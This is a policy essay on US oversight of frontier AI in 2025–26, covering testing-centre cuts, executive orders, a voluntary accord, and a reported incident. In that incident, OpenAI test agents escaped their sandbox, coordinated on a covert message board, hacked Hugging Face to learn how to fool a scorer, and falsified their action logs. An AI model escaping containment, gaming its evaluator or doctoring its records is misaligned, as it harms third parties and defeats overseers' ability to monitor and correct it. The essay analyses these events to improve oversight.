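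The changes to the centre's leadership were more serious. In April 2026 the White House asked a new director, who had worked at Anthropic, to resign days after he started. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute was still filling in as director in November, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. AP puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

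In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order. The centre kept testing models internally, so the government may have known as much as before, but outside researchers and the public knew less. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that three senior officials would leave the centre for the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

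Supporters of the change told AP that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. It may, but the change also takes the centre further from the kind of independence the NTSB has. An evaluator whose superiors want to keep America ahead may hesitate to report that the country's best model is dangerous. As long as the assessments stay secret, outsiders could not tell whether someone had toned one down.

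### Early access and the export restriction

Trump planned to sign an order on AI security on 21 May 2026 but cancelled the ceremony. He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up the following process:

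1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

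This is a capability threshold, but because the tests are classified, outsiders can't challenge it as they could the British nuclear proposals. The American threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not qualify. And 30 days is a maximum, so a developer who allowed one day of access would still be taking part.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that Trump's order could leave gaps if major developers decline to join or the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order that Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, while Trump's asks for their cooperation and rules out using its early-access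 section to create a mandatory licence.

But he left agencies' existing powers intact, and that summer the administration used an export restriction to block two Anthropic models. Export law lets the government forbid companies to supply certain technology to foreigners, and wilful breaches carry criminal penalties. The Congressional Research Service, which mentions only one model, suggested that Congress consider how forcing Anthropic to suspend access might affect other companies' compliance. A company that has seen the government block a competitor's product may well conclude that early access is not optional in practice.

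The restriction was the strongest act of oversight in the two years. But the administration was already in conflict with the company it restricted, so it is hard to know how much of the decision was due to the models' abilities.

### The accord and the orders around it

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have a committee of independent directors make sure managers fix the problems. Banks and other regulated businesses use similar arrangements.

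The accord is not binding. It sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies, and doesn't specify who counts as independent or whether the audits will be published. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical blog post, puts the accord's length at 308 words and argues that every signatory with a frontier lab already had all four layers. That may be too harsh, since a company can have a safety team without letting an outsider test whether it does its job. The post's stronger point is that the companies had spent September asking for more than they signed. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

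The accord could still have some legal effect. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that a signatory that breaks its commitments could face a case for deceptive practices, or for misleading investors if its shares are publicly traded. But a court would need a statement specific enough to be false, such as a claim that the company has hired an auditor, because a claim to have "robust" controls is hard to disprove.

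The dates that the companies agreed with the administration on 3 December help a little with this. CNA lists them:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for internal controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum standards for those controls, and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

A company could meet every one of these dates before its auditor had tested a single model.

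Trump also signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September. The order, as reproduced in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and gives companies no new duties. The newspaper describes the change as an attempt to improve the public's view of the technology, which would be closer to reassurance than to oversight. The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of the new term. If Congress adopted a narrower definition than the present one, some products could fall outside existing laws.

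In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force meant to keep the country dominant in AI. In December its members met the companies to discuss carrying out the accord. The force therefore both promotes the industry and follows up on its safety promises. Britain stopped combining these roles for North Sea oil after the Piper Alpha disaster.

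The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has stronger tools. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. AI Central reports that the investigation concerns how the companies contain their AI agents and what they disclose about those agents, and that the FTC plans to compel documents and testimony from executives. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors, so he can investigate them vigorously without sharing their fears about AI.

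### Whether the words came first

Several of the cuts to oversight came before officials' reassuring statements, which is evidence against the idea that reassurance weakened oversight. Trump revoked Biden's order three weeks before Vance spoke in Paris. The testing centre lost its director in April 2026 and its right to publish in June, months before Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax. The White House's control over the centre also seems to date from the spring, since Lutnick reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross in about April to help manage it.

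The record from September onwards fits better with reassurance alongside new but voluntary oversight. The "HOAX" post and the accord were only 15 days apart. Trump's words may have affected the form of the response, because a president who has called a danger imaginary would find it awkward to ask Congress for a licensing system to control it. If so, oversight still grew, but by less than it otherwise would have, though this can't be confirmed because nobody can observe the stronger measures he might have chosen.

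There is little sign that the September statements affected the binding measures. The export restriction came before the statements, and the FTC continued an investigation that was already weeks old.

### The administration's case and its critics

The administration's first argument is competition. Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that China would overtake the United States during a moratorium. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* reports that Kratsios argued at the United Nations in September against new international governance structures that could hold back innovation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance also presented cooperation with the companies as better than regulation at the signing of the accord.

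This argument works better against a long pause than against mandatory tests. If American companies were seven months ahead and every new model had to wait 30 days for a government review, their lead would fall to about six months. It wouldn't shrink by another month with each release, because engineers could work on the next model during the review. The lead would shrink more if the review also stopped companies from using the model internally, or if it found faults that took months to fix, though in the second case the delay would have a purpose.

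Despite their countries' competition, American and Chinese officials also discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents in September, but it was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Trump also argues that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. The export restriction and the FTC investigation support his claim about regulatory power. Criminal law is less useful here because the main federal law against hacking generally requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, which is hard to show when an AI agent breaks into a computer that nobody told it to attack.

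David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that companies already face enormous lawsuits if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and that they need nobody's permission to slow down. Product liability works well for harms a company can pay for, but it is too weak a deterrent for larger ones. For example, if a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% yearly risk of causing $5 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $50 billion a year. The company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion, and fear of lawsuits would justify only a tenth of the precautions the danger warrants.

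Voluntary measures also have defenders outside the government. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord a positive step in many ways but acknowledges that it leaves questions open. The National Law Review says that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules.

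Critics mostly object that no one independent can compel companies to act. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that letting companies police themselves, without a clear role for government testers, weakens the checks on systems that can cause real harm. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the accord "a recipe for disaster". AI Central worries instead that Congress will turn the accord into law and burden smaller developers with rules the largest companies wrote for themselves. Both criticisms could be right, because rules can be expensive for newcomers and still too weak to prevent a disaster.

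### Why two years in one country cannot settle causation

Trump's cancelled signing in May shows the main difficulty in judging whether officials' words affect what agencies do. He said he disliked the order's text because it might endanger the US lead over China. The wish to stay ahead can explain both why he plays down the danger and why he prefers voluntary measures, even if his words have no effect on any agency.

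There are also few separate episodes to study. One could count three periods of reassurance, in February 2025, May 2026 and September 2026. Even if oversight had weakened after all three, that would happen by chance one time in eight if oversight were equally likely to strengthen or weaken each time. Other events in 2026 make the comparison harder. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed security officials in the spring, AI agents broke out of their test environments over the summer, and there was an election in November. Any of these could have changed what agencies did, regardless of what the president said.

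Comparing the United States with another country would be imperfect. Britain gives its testing institute about eight times as much money, but it has fewer leading AI companies to protect and might have given the institute a larger budget regardless of what its ministers said. Comparing American agencies with one another might work better if researchers had monthly figures on how many models each agency tested, how long it had access and how many faults the developers fixed. But the early-access framework is classified, and the testing centre no longer publishes even its assessments of individual models.

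## What AI incidents and their investigations can tell those who set thresholds

The American government's assessments of AI models are now secret, so the fullest public record of how oversight of AI can fail comes from a company's accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents, copies that work through a task on their own using software tools. Without any human directing them to, hundreds of these agents got out of the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

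### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI had meant to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report that OpenAI published with it show that staff had several signs that this was not working:

- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission.
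- **27 June:** a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a cyber test and to the message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **5 July:** after agents had overloaded a shared internal service, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it, but the leaders of the response did not grasp what the message board meant.
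- **7 July:** the cyber tests resumed. Early the next day, agents reached the internet again by another route.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's staff did not connect the attack to their own agents until 20 July, after an alert about suspicious activity inside the company. By then the agents had also broken into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

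OpenAI concedes that some of these signs should have led to an earlier response. It also found that the monitors it uses to read models' written reasoning were not running on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle a different one. The June alert is also a reason for caution, because the tool worked and people investigated what it found, but they let the test continue.

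Under OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. During Columbia's last flight, by contrast, engineers in effect had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

### Who investigated what

OpenAI itself investigated the whole sequence. Outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, checked its main findings. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that its own Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review.

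METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such models under control, carried out a separate and narrower inquiry. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Three researchers worked at OpenAI for six days on seven questions they had agreed on with the company, mostly about which models took part, what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the sightings in May and the later break-in at OpenAI.

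OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 records of individual agents, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limitations of this sample, the company invited them back and gave them almost 1,200 records, selected by whether an agent had used the message board. The investigators revised their report considerably as a result. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on the company's willingness to provide the second sample.

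The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve by permitted means. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer would mark their work, so that they could fool it. OpenAI gives more weight to the agents' attempts to find solutions online, though it also describes their concern about the scorer. The scorer did not run the check the agents were trying to evade, so breaking into another company did not raise their scores. An analyst drawing a fault tree beforehand would probably not have included a break-in like this.

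The investigators acknowledged that they could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. The records were too long for three people to read, so they used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. They did not catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents involved in the attack, though METR reports that those instructions clearly ruled out other ways of solving the tasks.

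The agreement also barred the outside inquiry from assessing whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how well the company investigated and whether its remedies would work. The inquiry therefore could not cover why staff let the tests continue after the warnings in May and June. Much of the Three Mile Island and Columbia reports dealt with questions of that kind. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

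### Compared with an air-accident inquiry

| | NTSB inquiry | METR and Redwood inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Government agency separate from the regulator | Non-profits invited by the company, which set the dates |
| Evidence | Subpoenas and testimony under oath | Requests that the company could refuse |
| Publication | Companies check facts, but the board decides the text | Company could remove non-public information |
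| Follow-up | Staff track each recommendation for years | Company's remedies outside the scope |
| Time taken | Usually 12 to 24 months | Four weeks from agreement to report |

The non-profits were faster, which matters because a report that took two years might describe models that nobody uses any more. OpenAI's involvement does not discredit the inquiry, since the NTSB also depends on manufacturers for expertise. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models. It says that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

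The weakness is that the investigators depend on companies to invite them again, whereas NTSB investigators don't depend on an airline's willingness to report a crash. METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from calling in outsiders, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions.

Some officials can compel evidence. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, Axios reports, and the Federal Trade Commission is also investigating. But both are looking for breaches of the law, which gives employees a reason to say as little as possible. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that European incident-reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI used only internally.

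### Two proposals for a permanent board

Democratic Senator Ed Markey has introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them, as with the NTSB. According to ExecutiveGov, the board could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings and recommendations, but it would have no power to regulate. It would also examine near misses and failures of government oversight, and run a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses. The main argument for the board, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*, is that AI companies have a conflict of interest when they investigate their own incidents.

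Republican Morgan Luttrell and Democrat Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in the House on 18 November 2026. It would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend government networks and critical infrastructure. The board would decide by majority vote whether to open a review, but it could not enforce rules or assign liability. Infosecurity Magazine's summary mentions provisions on conflicts of interest and access to information, but not subpoena power.

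If CISA had missed a warning, a board inside CISA would have to criticise its own agency, a conflict that the NTSB's independence avoids. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022 within CISA's parent department, Homeland Security, is also a discouraging precedent. It had no subpoena power, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were examining a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. Markey's board would be harder to abolish because it would have its own statute, but a president could still choose sympathetic members or leave seats empty.

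Both bills are also limited because they start from cyber incidents. A model could help someone make a pathogen without ever breaking into a computer, and it is unclear whether either board could investigate that. A board would also have to hire people who can interpret the records it obtains. A subpoena can produce a million pages of agents' messages, but METR's researchers needed OpenAI's staff to explain how the records had come about. AI companies pay people with these skills far more than the government does.

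Neither proposed board could stop a company from running a model. That is a fair objection if Congress treats a board as a substitute for regulation, but a weaker one otherwise, since the NTSB has no such power either. The bills to create the boards, like the pending aviation bills, will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January.

### Turning incidents into a rate

Anyone who wants to compare AI with a risk threshold needs a rate as well as a story. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, reported unsanctioned actions by agents in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8.2%. For a sample this small, statisticians often use Wilson's formula to find the 95% interval:

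(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 10/122, *n* = 122 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%. Even at a rate of 4.5%, 100 more such tests would have a 99% chance of producing at least one unsanctioned action. Testers should therefore build their test environments to handle unsanctioned actions.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If the 122 runs were instead about ten attempts at each of 12 tasks, and a single task produced all ten cases, the evidence would be closer to 1 case in 12, with an interval from about 1.5% to 35%. The failures in the Hugging Face incident are similarly hard to count. There were 700 if each agent that joined in counts separately, or one if the shared attack counts as a single failure.

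A rate per test run also does not measure how often a model would misbehave in public use. Testers often switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into infrastructure while attempting these tasks. The tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. If the same factor applied to the British runs, 8.2% would become about 0.08%, or some 800 cases in a million similar tasks. Nobody has shown that it does apply, and hacking tests are rare in public use.

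But the agents attacked Hugging Face from a test in which OpenAI had left out its usual safeguards, so the rate without safeguards is the relevant one for this kind of internal testing. It would also be more relevant if someone stole a model and ran it without safeguards. A threshold that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered this incident, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

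### Which accident lessons carry over

David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, resigned in autumn 2026 and published an essay in *The Atlantic* about the company's culture. He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over," according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He objects to OpenAI's "iterative deployment," in which the company releases a system and strengthens the safeguards as problems appear, and wants safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes his argument that AI companies have much less redundancy than those industries, even though an irreversible loss of control would do far more harm than a meltdown.

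OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It did both in 2026, but some of the pauses came after the Hugging Face attack. Those pauses are better evidence that the company reacts to accidents than that it anticipates them.

A weakness of Robinson's comparison is that nuclear power and aviation got many of their own rules by trial and error, after accidents. AI companies can copy the resulting habits without repeating the accidents, but only where the habits suit AI. Three of these habits can be checked against the Hugging Face record.

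**Counting near misses as failures** carries over well. If OpenAI had written a safety case for its tests, it would have needed at least the following assumptions, and the company had evidence against each before the attack.

| Assumption | Evidence against it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot reach the internet | An internal team saw them do so | Late May |
| Agents work separately | The same team saw the message board | Late May |
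| Staff will stop a test that goes wrong | On-call staff let it continue | 27 June |
| The repairs have closed the way out | Agents reached the internet again | 8 July |

The first two assumptions were not independent either, because both relied on the same internal service. A company that updated its safety case after every near miss would have had to rewrite this one in May. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' frameworks often leave out safety margins, and a record of these updates could also help companies set them.

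Computers record much of what agents do, so near misses should be easier to find in AI than in aviation. But there may be too many alerts. Suppose a company runs a million agents a day, ten of them do something dangerous, and a monitor catches all ten but also flags 1 in 1,000 of the harmless ones. Staff get about 1,010 alerts a day, of which about 1% are real. At half an hour each, checking them takes about 500 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 60 people. People who find nothing in 99 alerts out of 100 will soon start to dismiss them, so a company has to reserve its strictest response for the most serious kinds of alert, as OpenAI plans to.

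**Whoever controls the schedule should not control the risk estimates.** The incident provides less evidence for this one. OpenAI's report does not explain why the on-call staff let the June test continue, and they may simply have misjudged it. Robinson's description of a company that "sprints from one launch to the next" suggests that time pressure could have mattered, but it is one former employee's view. At OpenAI, an internal safety group assesses the risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who also decide when to launch. Moving the assessment outside the company would remove that conflict of interest. But the outside assessors would still depend on the company for access to the model, and the FAA's dependence on Boeing's employees shows how much can go wrong with such an arrangement.

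**Deciding in advance what stops the work** would probably have made the most difference of the three. Suppose OpenAI had had a rule that if any agent reached the internet without permission, all tests of that kind would stop until someone outside the team approved a restart. The tests would then have stopped after the sighting in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. Staff can apply such a rule by recognising an event, without estimating its probability. OpenAI is now defining which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, and who may stop a test or approve its restart.

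Approving a restart deserves as much care as ordering a stop. OpenAI halted its cyber tests in July, then resumed them within days, after closing the escape routes it knew about. It had not yet understood that the agents were cooperating, and they found another way out within about a day. Similarly, in 2005 NASA removed one source of loose foam, and the next shuttle flight lost a large piece from somewhere else.

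A list of stopping events also has gaps, because people can list only what they have thought of. A message board run by agents might not have been on anyone's list in April. A company can partly fill these gaps by also stopping for behaviour that staff cannot explain, but this will often interrupt research that turns out to be harmless.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Airliner designs change slowly enough that the safety record of one is some evidence about the next. AI companies replace their models within months, and a model can change considerably during training. OpenAI found that agents' unauthorised communication rose during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, so a test in the first week would not have shown how the model behaved by the end of the run.

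AI's one compensating advantage is that tests are quick. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the July tests alone, so a company could collect in days the 30,000 failure-free runs that the 3/*n* rule requires for a limit of 1 in 10,000. But those results would apply to one model under one set of conditions, and the company would have to start again with the next model.

It would also be reliable only if the model behaved the same way outside tests. The agents in July reasoned at length about how the scorer worked. They believed it would read the records of their actions, so they tried to falsify those records. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records it examined. Investigators of AI incidents therefore have to consider whether the model tried to falsify the evidence, a problem that air-crash investigators don't have with wreckage.

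Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when nothing suggests a test, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will measure a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the real one. Missing safeguards can make a measured rate too high, and a model's awareness of the test can make it too low. Without knowing how large each effect is, nobody can say whether the 8.2% from the British runs is above or below the real rate.

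The possibility of irreversible harm is the hardest difference to deal with, because no authority could wait for such an accident and then correct its threshold. Nuclear regulators face a milder version of this problem. They limit the frequency of large radioactive releases, but also that of core damage, which happens more often and can lead to a large release. An AI regulator could similarly limit how often agents escape from their developer's control. To connect that limit to the risk of a catastrophe, the regulator would need to know what share of escapes could end in one.

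After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios. Even counting only one incident per company, the three companies had at least three in 2026. If incidents continued at that rate and a regulator wanted the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe to stay below 1 in 10,000, each incident could have no more than a 1 in 30,000 chance of becoming catastrophic. To judge whether that is plausible, we would need to know whether the agents in July might have done something much worse in other circumstances. METR had proposed investigating that question after incidents of this kind, but its agreement with OpenAI did not include it.
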